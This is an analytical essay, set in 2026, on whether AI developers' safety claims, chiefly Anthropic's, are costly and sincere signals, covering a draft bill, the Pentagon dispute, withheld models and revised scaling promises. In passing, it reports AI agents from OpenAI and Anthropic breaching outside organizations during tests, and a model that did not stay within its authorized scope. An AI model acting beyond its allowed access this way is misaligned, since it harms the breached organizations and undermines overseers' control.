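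Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only by showing a foreseeable and imminent danger that the model would kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or cause losses above $1 billion. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the suspension, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* says the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, so it would replace Illinois' audit requirement with a federal one.

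Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a compromise bill already before the House. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than anything other leading developers had proposed. He praised its provisions on auditors' access to information, but considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on regulators' power to write detailed rules. He also objected that the government would not license the evaluators, who might then compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits.

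Others were much harsher. thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, collected several of their objections:

- Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law. It appeared to stop states from suspending dangerous models, while setting a very high bar for the federal government. The court would have to weigh the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, but the text did not ask it to weigh anything on the other side.
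- Nate Soares, who has long warned of extinction from AI, said it would make it even harder for a court to block an AI that threatened everyone.
- Bores pointed out that Anthropic's own June framework had opposed overriding state law unless the federal rules matched or exceeded the strongest measures in that framework. He thought the draft failed this test.

thezvi concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of a government that might enforce rules against it than of a government unable to enforce rules against anyone.

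Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. thezvi records that he promised to revise the section on state law so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He defended the court's involvement as a guard against abuse. He said the threshold of $1 billion or 50 people came from California law but probably needed to be reconsidered. He also said the draft had been improved after the summer's incidents to let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release, and to require developers to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems.

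thezvi accepted that the power over internal use was a big improvement. He was not persuaded about the threshold, since the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have fallen below it.

The draft looks more like ordinary regulatory capture than a plan to raise rivals' costs, because its limits on the government would protect every large developer. Anthropic also had an honest reason to want a judge involved, since the administration had recently forced it to withdraw two models. Bullock noted that even someone serious about safety might limit powers that a hostile president could abuse.

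That reason does not explain the restrictions on states, which had not threatened the company in this way. Cimino's explanation was that some members of Congress won't pass an AI law unless it constrains the states. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic lobbied in 2025 against a federal bill that would have blocked state AI laws, so it had not always wanted such restrictions. But that bill, unlike the draft, offered no federal standard in exchange. The company's response to a stronger bill that leaves state law alone would be better evidence of its motives than the draft is. If it included the restrictions only to win votes, it should support such a bill.

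### When safety claims bring retaliation

Albergotti reported in May 2025 that Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium had angered White House staff working on AI, who also complained about the former Biden officials the company had hired. Most other technology executives were trying to win the new administration's favor at the time.

The hostility later cost Anthropic government business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. A federal district court ruled in August that the government's actions had been retaliatory, but an appeals panel upheld the military's national-security designation in September (Nolan, 2026).

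On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but that officials seemed to have learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards.

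Anthropic argued that the jailbreak revealed only minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without one. The company had previously told customers that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers could hardly release any. It repeated that the government should have the power to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

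The government lifted the controls at the end of June, after nearly three weeks. Nobody has published the cost to Anthropic, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. The company's reported third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or $890 million a week. If the two models accounted for a tenth of sales and none of those customers switched to an older Claude model, three weeks of controls would have cost about $270 million, not far below the most the company could have earned from government contracts in a year.

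It is unclear whether the June order was retaliation. Two days after it, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved his department right to have thrown Anthropic out "forever" (Fortune, 2026). His statement is evidence of hostility, but another department issued the order. The order may instead have reflected real concern about security. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trump officials had dismissed security risks from AI for months but began to take them seriously after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April.

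On this second reading, Anthropic was harmed because officials believed its warning that the model was unusually dangerous in the wrong hands. That belief gave them a reason to restrict the model when they heard of a jailbreak. A developer that said less about its model's abilities might have attracted less attention.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The risks include investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff (Newsbeast, *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*). Nolan adds that the military dispute might lead private customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection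 in their contracts. The indirect losses could therefore be much larger than the lost government revenue.

Axios, quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), found no sign in the filing that Anthropic planned to change its behavior. The filing is a little more informative than a promise in a press release, because a company can face legal claims if it misleads investors.

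### A return that changes sign

One administration can reward a developer for a safety claim and the next can punish it for the same claim. In the two-type model, this changes the private return, *R*, and therefore which developers make the claim.

Suppose a safety claim earns a developer 6 from recruits and customers, whoever is in power. The sincere developer pays 10 to do what it claims. It values that work at 8, slightly more than in the earlier example, so it needs a return of at least 2. The insincere developer still needs a return of at least 5.

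| Government | Political return | Total return *R* | Sincere developer's gain | Insincere developer's gain | Who claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | +2 | 8 | 6 | 3 | Both |
| Hostile | −3 | 3 | 1 | −2 | Only the sincere developer |
| Very hostile | −6 | 0 | −2 | −5 | Neither |

Under a friendly government, sincere and insincere developers both make the safety claim, so observers cannot use it to tell them apart. The claim becomes informative under a moderately hostile government, because the insincere developer drops it. If the government is extremely hostile, the sincere developer also stops making the claim, and observers would be wrong to take its silence for indifference to safety.

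This is a reason to give more weight to developers' statements from 2025 than to those from 2023. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, when, as CSIS recalls, safety was at the top of many governments' agendas. By 2024 it was opposing SB 1047. An insincere developer would have made the same shift, but so might a sincere one that wanted federal rules and disliked a particular state bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 when the White House was already angry with the company. Amodei cites the endorsement as one of the company's sacrifices, because regulation was unpopular at the time and supporting it was "politically perilous." He makes a similar point about his June 2026 call for a government power to block models, which he says brought intense attacks.

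The argument is fair, but it covers only the federal government. California's legislature favored SB 53, so a developer that supported the bill could hope to gain goodwill there while losing some in Washington. Anthropic was also not alone in opposing the moratorium, as the lopsided Senate vote showed. Given what followed, Anthropic's total political return in 2025 was probably negative, but the company may not have foreseen how negative it would be.

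A patient insincere developer might also keep making safety claims under a hostile government because it expects a friendlier one. In the example, it loses 2 a year under the hostile government and gains 3 a year under the friendly one. If two hostile years remain, it loses 4 by continuing, and would then gain 12 over a friendly four-year term. Suppose that going quiet now would permanently destroy its reputation, and that it would give up if the next government were also hostile. It should then keep making the claims if it thinks the chance of a friendly successor is better than one in three. Safety claims made shortly before a likely change of power are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than claims made when hostility is expected to last.

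By October 2026 such a change seemed possible. thezvi expected the Republicans to lose the House, and probably the Senate, in the midterm elections, and reported that Meta had withdrawn $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the campaign to back opponents of AI regulation. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* was less hopeful for Anthropic, because voters in both parties dislike data centers and fear for their jobs, and a new Congress might turn on AI companies in general. Legislators who want to punish the whole industry may not treat careful developers any better than the rest.

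Even so, asking for strict rules had become politically easier than in 2025. If politics had been holding Anthropic back, Anthropic should have made bolder requests as this happened, but the draft it showed to Congress was, on balance, weaker than a compromise from the summer. Cimino says stricter reporting rules, requirements for evaluators and policies on the pace of development are still to come.

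## Refused contracts and withheld models: costs that were later repaid

Anthropic's refusal to give the military unrestricted use of Claude led to the federal ban of February 2026, but it also won the company admirers and new users. Critics have asked whether the refusal was really a sacrifice, since it attracted customers. That depends on what Anthropic expected when it refused.

### Expected and realized costs

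The *expected cost* of a decision is the average of its possible costs, weighted by how likely the decision-maker thinks each one is. The *realized cost* is what the decision turns out to cost. Only the expected cost is relevant to motive, because the decision-maker doesn't know the realized cost when deciding.

Suppose a confident developer and a worried one each refuse a $200 million contract, and the favorable publicity brings each of them $800 million in new business. Both end up $600 million ahead. The confident developer was sure of the publicity, so it expected this gain when it refused. The worried developer thought the publicity was only 20% likely and saw a 50% chance of a government ban that would cost it another $1 billion, so its expected loss was $540 million (200 + 500 − 160).

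The two developers' accounts look the same afterwards. But in the two-type model, a sincere developer accepts a net cost only up to what the conduct is worth to it. Assuming the worried developer cared only about average outcomes, it must therefore have valued its principles at $540 million or more, while the confident one may not have valued them at all.

An insincere developer can also look noble because it forecast badly. If the government had unexpectedly banned the confident developer, and the developer had gained no publicity, it would have lost $1.2 billion and outsiders might have admired it for a sacrifice it hadn't intended.

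### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. It also had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic CEO claps back after Trump officials accuse firm of AI fear-mongering*.

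In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Amodei refused on February 26. According to The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* (2026), he argued that AI surveillance posed new risks to liberty. He also said that AI might one day be useful in fully autonomous weapons, but that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist.

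Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Claude a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from its systems and from the work contractors do for it. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. By mid-June, Fortune reported, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models.

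OpenAI made its own agreement with the department around the same time. Amodei criticized the deal in an internal post that soon leaked, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo* (2026). The significance of the contrast between the companies depends on OpenAI's terms. If OpenAI agreed to uses that Anthropic had refused, the two made different choices about the same offer. If OpenAI got similar limits in writing, Anthropic may have suffered heavy losses over limits it could have negotiated.

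### What Anthropic could have foreseen

Anthropic's executives could have foreseen some benefit to the brand, since Fast Company was asking whether the quarrel might be good for Anthropic even before Amodei's final refusal. The Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic was too cautious matched the image the company had been promoting, most recently in Super Bowl commercials that mocked OpenAI for experimenting with ads in ChatGPT.

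Anthropic also knew about the threats. The US government had said it might use emergency powers to force the company to comply, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic says it won't give US military unconditional AI use* (2026). Hegseth had threatened to apply the supply-chain label, and PPC Land reported that, as far as Anthropic knew, no American company had ever received it. Anthropic therefore knew of no earlier case from which to estimate the damage.

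The label was a much bigger financial risk than losing the agreement. At the end of February, Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $19 billion. If customers alarmed by the label had withdrawn a tenth of that, the company would have lost $1.9 billion a year. Even an 11% chance of losing that much for a single year would have had an expected cost of about as much as the entire $200 million agreement.

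Anthropic had two reasons to hope for less damage, one of them legal. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published after the designation letter arrived, explained that the designation covered only Claude's use as a direct part of contracts with the department. It added that the company had said the same the previous Friday, one day after the refusal. Anthropic had apparently concluded early that a lawful designation would not affect most of its customers, though it could not be sure that the government would follow the law.

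The other reason was that the department needed Claude. In his February 26 statement, Amodei stressed how widely the military used it for critical work, and a supplier in that position might expect the customer to back down. Semafor reported that the White House was looking for a way to let the military keep using Claude until an internal post by Amodei leaked on March 4. In it he had railed against OpenAI and called Trump a petty dictator. Amodei apologized (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). Hegseth had made his determination the day before the leak, so the leak did not cause it. But the post, rather than the refusal, may have caused some of Anthropic's later losses.

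### Marketing or principle

Jack Poulson, a journalist who left Google in protest over its work on a censored search engine for China, suspected that the refusal was a calculated marketing strategy. In The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand*, he called the dispute "on brand" and suggested that it helped Anthropic's employees "still feel welcome in liberal circles." The magazine also said that Claude runs inside Maven, Palantir's targeting system, and that military planners have used it to produce ranked target lists for strikes in Iran.

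The Maven example is fair evidence that Anthropic isn't a pacifist company, but it is a weaker argument about the refusal, because Anthropic had never objected to most military work. Amodei estimated that it accepted about 98 or 99% of military uses. The uses it refused may have been worth very little in sales, but refusing them put all its other business with the department at risk.

Poulson's point about employees is stronger. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its reputation for safety, and some might have left if it had dropped the prohibitions. An insincere developer with sincere employees could therefore have refused just to keep them. Outsiders would still learn from such a refusal that the staff can restrain the company, but they would learn little about what its leaders want.

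The leaked post is hard to explain as marketing. A company trying to profit from a principled image probably wouldn't have planned to insult the president during a dispute with his administration. Real anger explains the post better, though Amodei may have been as angry about a rival's success as about surveillance.

Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic enforced its terms in private. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government told the court that Anthropic had once objected that a possible military operation would violate Claude's terms of use. If the company raised this objection before the dispute became public, it risked its relationship with a large customer without getting any publicity for doing so.

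Much of the disagreement is about what a purely commercial company would have done in Anthropic's place. An observer might think Anthropic is 30% likely to be sincere and that a sincere developer would have refused 80% of the time. If they think an insincere developer would have refused only 10% of the time, the refusal should raise their estimate of Anthropic's sincerity to 77%. If they agree with Poulson that the publicity made refusal attractive, they might replace the 10% with 60%, and their estimate should rise only to 36%. Given the threats, 60% looks too high for executives with a fast-growing business to protect, but 10% doesn't account for how the decision would affect staff and the brand.

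### Whether the refusal paid for itself

In March, Claude passed ChatGPT in app downloads, reportedly helped by the dispute. Supporters chalked encouraging messages outside Anthropic's headquarters. But the app is free to download, and Anthropic would need about 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month to replace $200 million of revenue in a year.

The company's total revenue did not grow noticeably faster after the refusal. thezvi, in *AI #163*, put annualized revenue at $9 billion at the start of the year, $19 billion at the end of February and $30 billion by early April. Revenue therefore grew about 45% a month before the refusal and 44% a month after it. New subscribers may still have helped, since percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger. But most of the growth would probably have happened without the dispute.

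The costs may appear later than the downloads did. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of possible "material revenue losses" from the ban and the designation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Government contracts bring in under 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so large losses would have to come from private customers who also work for the military.

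The courts are still deciding how many of those customers have to drop Claude. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation, made under a law about adversaries who might compromise military systems. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals panel in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a procurement law that covers risks from "any person," hostile or not. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse wrote that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in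 three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The courts also disagreed about why the government penalized Anthropic. The panel in Washington concluded that the exclusion resulted from the refused contract term, not the company's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. If that is right, Anthropic would have been excluded even if it had refused quietly, so it had little to lose by going public. If the California court is right, speaking publicly itself harmed the company, which makes the marketing explanation less plausible.

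### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

Amodei says Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to a limited group of partners for cyberdefense, through Project Glasswing. It made Mythos-class models generally available in June. The model's dangers, a shortage of computing capacity and a desire for publicity could each explain the restriction.

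The argument that Anthropic withheld Mythos because it was dangerous rests on the model's capabilities. thezvi wrote that Mythos had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and that an immediate release would probably have caused chaos. The choice of partners fits this explanation, since they could use the model to repair software before attackers had anything similar. So does Anthropic's decision in June to restrict Mythos 5 but not the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, the time for repairs was limited, though this is Anthropic's own assessment.

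A shortage of computing capacity is also plausible. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled between January and early April, and few suppliers could add data centers that fast. The Indian Express reports that computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, or 55% of its revenue.

A chip shortage would have reduced the revenue Anthropic lost by withholding Mythos. Suppose an hour on a chip earns $10 running Anthropic's older models and would earn $12 running Mythos. Withholding Mythos costs $2 an hour if the chip runs older models instead, but $12 if it would otherwise stand idle. A shortage alone would not explain why Anthropic chose partners for their work on cyberdefense, when it could have sold the scarce access to the highest bidders. Anthropic's capacity plans for those months would help establish how much a shortage mattered, especially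 if they showed whether the June release followed new safeguards or new chips.

Publicity followed, since a model too dangerous to release makes a good story. However, Anthropic could have got most of that attention by announcing the danger and releasing the model a few weeks later, but it waited about two months. Some of the attention was also unwelcome, as the Commerce Department's order in June showed.

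Amodei says the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." That loss is hard to check. Some of the four months from February to June would have gone into ordinary testing, so the two months after the April announcement are better evidence of restraint. Annualized revenue of $30 billion is $2.5 billion a month. If a general release in April would have raised revenue by 5%, the two-month wait cost about $250 million, more than the whole Pentagon agreement.

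Even if danger was the main reason, that does not prove Anthropic was sincere. As with the data-retention rule, an insincere developer could have done the same out of fear of lawsuits and regulation. Outsiders can be more confident that Anthropic believed its warnings than that it acted on them for the public's sake.

### Three other withheld models

In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Few companies want to give a model access to their systems if it might do things nobody asked for. By contrast, customers would gladly have bought Mythos, which Anthropic feared would do what malicious users asked.

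OpenAI therefore probably gave up less by waiting. Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July had also already shown how much such behavior could damage OpenAI's reputation. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI acts on bad test results, at least under pressure, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a dangerous model that customers liked.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, then released it in stages until November. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the decision made GPT-2 famous. OpenAI gave up almost no revenue by waiting, since it was not yet selling language models. It may really have feared misuse, but a delay that cost it so little doesn't prove that it did.

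Anthropic's delay in releasing the first Claude shows how a decision can cost a company more than it expected. Anthropic had a working version in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. CSET praised the delay in its 2023 brief as a costly signal. The cost looks enormous in hindsight because ChatGPT became the best-known AI product in the world, but in the summer of 2022 hardly anyone expected chatbots to be so popular. Anthropic may have thought it was giving up only a small head start in a small market. If so, it deserves credit only for a sacrifice of that size.

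### Amodei's list

In October 2026 the safety advocate Nathan Calvin of Encode AI asked what Anthropic really was, and listed nine reasons for doubt. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy. He also cited a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, that blamed misconfigured tests for Claude's intrusions into outside systems.

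Amodei replied on October 21 with nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer at a high commercial cost. As thezvi notes, he also pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. The table pairs his examples with possible ulterior motives. Most of these are guesses, and none rules out a sincere motive as well.

| Anthropic's decision | Cost, by Amodei's account | Possible ulterior motive |
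|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Political danger | Goodwill in state capitals |
| Strict biological safeguards | Frustrated scientists; rivals advertise looser limits | Avoiding blame for an attack |
| Delaying Mythos | Part of a lead of several months | Publicity; saving computing capacity |
| Calling for a government power to block models | Intense attacks | Rules that also bind rivals |
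| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Possible serious damage to the company's future | Keeping staff; attracting users |
| Supporting export controls | Trouble with important partners | Holding back Chinese rivals |
| Refusing sales to Chinese-controlled companies | Significant short-term business | Goodwill in Washington |
| Publishing long reports on risk | A great deal of staff effort | Advertising how powerful the models are |
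| Contributing 5% in stock to a public benefit fund | The value of the stock | A better image before the share sale |

Amodei called four of Calvin's examples ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have better handled the letter to Congress, the draft bill and a remark about being unable to "do safety from second place". thezvi suspected that other legitimate considerations had forced several of the nine decisions, sometimes in ways the public could not see, and did not think any of the nine were schemes.

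Anthropic's strategy makes this kind of doubt hard to avoid. Amodei wants responsible conduct to benefit the company, so that competitors will copy it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) quotes him as asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. The better this works, the more Anthropic can expect to gain from its next responsible act, and the less that act reveals about its motives.

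### How to test a suspicion

If a critic can find an ulterior motive for any act, finding one doesn't show that a developer is insincere. The suspicion is useful only if an insincere developer would have behaved differently from a sincere one. Four questions, based on the definitions of the two types, can reveal such differences.

An estimate of what a developer gave up should compare its decision with the best alternative available at the time, based on what the developer knew then. For Mythos, the alternative was a general release in April with whatever computing capacity the company could spare. Internal forecasts would be the best evidence. Later sales figures can make the sacrifice look larger or smaller than it was, as the first Claude and the Pentagon dispute show.

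Outsiders can't reward a sacrifice they don't know about, so a developer that makes one in private is more likely to be sincere. By this measure, Anthropic's month-long delay in training a new model, which it later disclosed in its prospectus, is better evidence of sincerity than Project Glasswing. The delay would be stronger evidence if the company had not expected to sell shares and publish such a document.

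A restriction is weaker evidence of sincerity if the developer can later undo it. Suppose a restriction costs a developer $5 million a month and earns it $20 million of goodwill in the first month, then nothing. An insincere developer keeps the restriction for a month, gains $15 million, and then drops the restriction if it can do so quietly. Observers who judge after one month can't distinguish it from a sincere developer. An irrevocable gift of stock avoids this problem, but it gives no evidence of how the developer will behave next year.

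*Did the conduct continue after attention faded?* In the same example, a developer that still has the restriction after six months has spent $30 million for $20 million of goodwill, a loss that an insincere developer would avoid. Anthropic had still not accepted the Pentagon's terms in November, nine months after it refused them. This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it would otherwise be, because Hegseth had declared the company out "forever," and giving in might have gained it nothing.

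The biological safeguards are better evidence that Anthropic's concern for safety is sincere. They cost Anthropic some sales every day, rivals use them to win customers, and the company could loosen them gradually with few people noticing. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, says researchers joke about how strict the safeguards are. Fear of being blamed for an attack could still explain them. An outsider could test this by checking whether Anthropic keeps the safeguards strict where the law protects it from liability, and whether it loosens them once competitors have done so and it can no longer be singled out.

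## The cost of being found out: broken promises, the law and investors

A developer that wants only the credit for a safeguard will loosen it once the credit stops, unless it fears discovery. The two-type model represents this deterrent as the exposure cost, *qL*, where *q* is the chance that outsiders discover an empty claim and *L* is the loss that follows. Better audits raise *q*, but they won't deter developers if customers, staff and investors ignore the results.

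### The promise Anthropic dropped

Under Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause even if its rivals carried on. The third version of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), Anthropic now promises to consider delaying development if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

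Anthropic argued that if it alone stopped, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that the change was not a U-turn. The argument has some merit, since a pause by one of several evenly matched developers might delay dangerous capabilities very little. But it applied equally in 2023, although Anthropic could answer that at the time it hoped its rivals would make the same commitment.

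The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, objects that any slowdown now depends on Anthropic's position in the AI race. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, was already critical of the policy because she thought Anthropic worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about present harms, such as chatbot errors. She thinks the company wanted to show that it was "open for business," so it dropped a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests.

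The new wording makes a future breach harder to prove. Under the old promise, an outsider who learned that Anthropic had trained a model past a threshold without the safeguards would have had a clear case. Now the company could reply that it was not in the lead, that the added risk was not material, or that it had considered a delay and decided against one. The risk reports make a breach easier to prove, because they give outsiders something to check. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the evaluator METR questioned a risk report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

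Nobody had to detect the February change, because Anthropic published it. With *q* equal to 1, the episode is evidence about *L* alone, and the visible loss was small:

- *Staff.* The known resignations of 2026 show little reaction to the revision.
- *Customers.* Annualized revenue, which was $19 billion at the end of February, kept growing by about 45% a month.
- *Funding.* By June 30 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in all and still held about $131 billion of it, according to thezvi. In July Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) judged its position to be arguably the strongest of any AI developer.

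A fairly large loss could go unnoticed in these figures. If the revision had cut one month's growth by five percentage points, Anthropic would have lost about $950 million in annualized revenue, and outsiders would have seen only slightly slower growth that month. The dispute with the Pentagon also peaked that week, so a customer who disliked the revision may have stayed because of Amodei's refusal.

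Some of the loss may also come later, if applicants and officials trust Anthropic's next promise less. That would reduce the private return on future claims without affecting this year's sales.

Still, the revision is not evidence that *L* is large. In the original example, *q* was 0.2 and *L* was 20, so the exposure cost was 4. If *L* is only 2, the exposure cost is 2 even if discovery is certain. The insincere developer would then make the claim for any return of 3 or more, while the sincere developer still needs 4.

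### Revising a promise and breaking it

Anthropic's defenders can say that it broke no promises, because it warned in 2023 that its commitments might change and then changed them publicly. This openness matters to people who have not yet decided whether to deal with the company. For example, an applicant in March 2026 could read the new policy and ask for more money or go elsewhere.

It does less for people who had already relied on the promise. Someone who joined in early 2024 and accepted the hypothetical discount of $50,000 a year had given up about $100,000 by the time of the revision, partly in exchange for a commitment that no longer existed. The warning that the policy would change also applies more clearly to some changes than to others. A reader in 2023 would have expected new tests and thresholds, but might reasonably have assumed that the promise to pause would remain.

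A promise that is easy to revise is also limited evidence of how much a developer would give up to keep it. Suppose a developer has promised to pause, and pausing would cost it $5 billion. Secretly breaking the promise carries a 30% chance of a $10 billion loss, or $3 billion on average. Announcing a revision would certainly be noticed, but would cost only $1 billion in goodwill. A developer interested only in money would revise the promise, so it never had more than $1 billion at stake. A job applicant who took the promise as proof that the developer would accept a $5 billion loss would have overestimated that amount by a factor of five.

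A developer could make its promises harder to revise by committing to a year's notice or requiring an outside body's consent. Without such protection, outsiders can judge a revision by its timing. A revision made just as a promise starts to bind looks more like an attempt to avoid it than one made years before the promise could apply, which looks like a correction.

The timing is awkward for Anthropic, which by Amodei's account first had Mythos-class models in February 2026, the same month it dropped the promise. It did show restraint with a dangerous model, withholding Mythos from general release for about two months. But dropping the promise left outsiders without a standard for judging whether two months was enough.

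### The summer's incidents

The incidents of summer 2026, in which developers' agents reached outside systems during tests, provide more evidence about *q*. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack against it, on July 16, three days after the attack ended. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible. A company with good security staff and no reason to protect the attacker is effective at detecting such incidents.

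Anthropic disclosed its own cases on July 30. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, so the disclosure came at least three months after the earliest evaluations. Either Anthropic failed to notice the breaches because its monitoring was poor, or it noticed them and was slow to tell the public. It deserves some credit for volunteering the information.

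Anthropic's disclosure may deserve less credit than it would have a month earlier. OpenAI's trouble gave Anthropic a reason to search its own records, and confessing is less damaging when a rival has just admitted something worse. A critic summarized in *What could be more topical on the EAF* alleges that something similar happened in 2024, with Anthropic giving up concealed non-disparagement clauses only after the public had criticized OpenAI for the same practice. If the allegation is right, one developer's chance of being found out depends partly on scandals at another.

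A quick disclosure can also include a new claim that turns out to be wrong. Anthropic, for example, had to walk back its letter to Congress about the intrusions.

Neither company seems to have lost much business. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI told investors in October that its growth had accelerated since the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and put its annualized revenue at $50 billion. The figure needs some caution because OpenAI was courting those investors at the time. Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026) reports that the company mainly blamed $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice and high prices. Anthropic would hardly have needed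 that computing power if customers had been leaving in large numbers.

Developers can even use an alarming period to strengthen their safety brands. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported that both companies had treated Jacob Coxon's resignation as an opportunity to highlight their safety efforts when they needed fresh capital. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the agency that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing risks. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had just paused training of its most advanced models. That pause was expensive, but OpenAI chose it to deal with a danger, so outsiders can learn little from it about what customers would have done.

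### What the law punishes

American law distinguishes vague self-praise, which lawyers call *puffery*, from statements that someone could prove false. A developer runs little legal risk when it says it takes safety seriously, because no court could easily measure seriousness and a reasonable listener would not rely on the phrase. But the claim "We test every model for dangerous biological knowledge before release" is false if the developer skipped the test for any model.

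Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC's 1983 policy statement defines deception as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that matters to their choices. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. In consumer law, *L* can therefore be much larger for a second offense than for the first.

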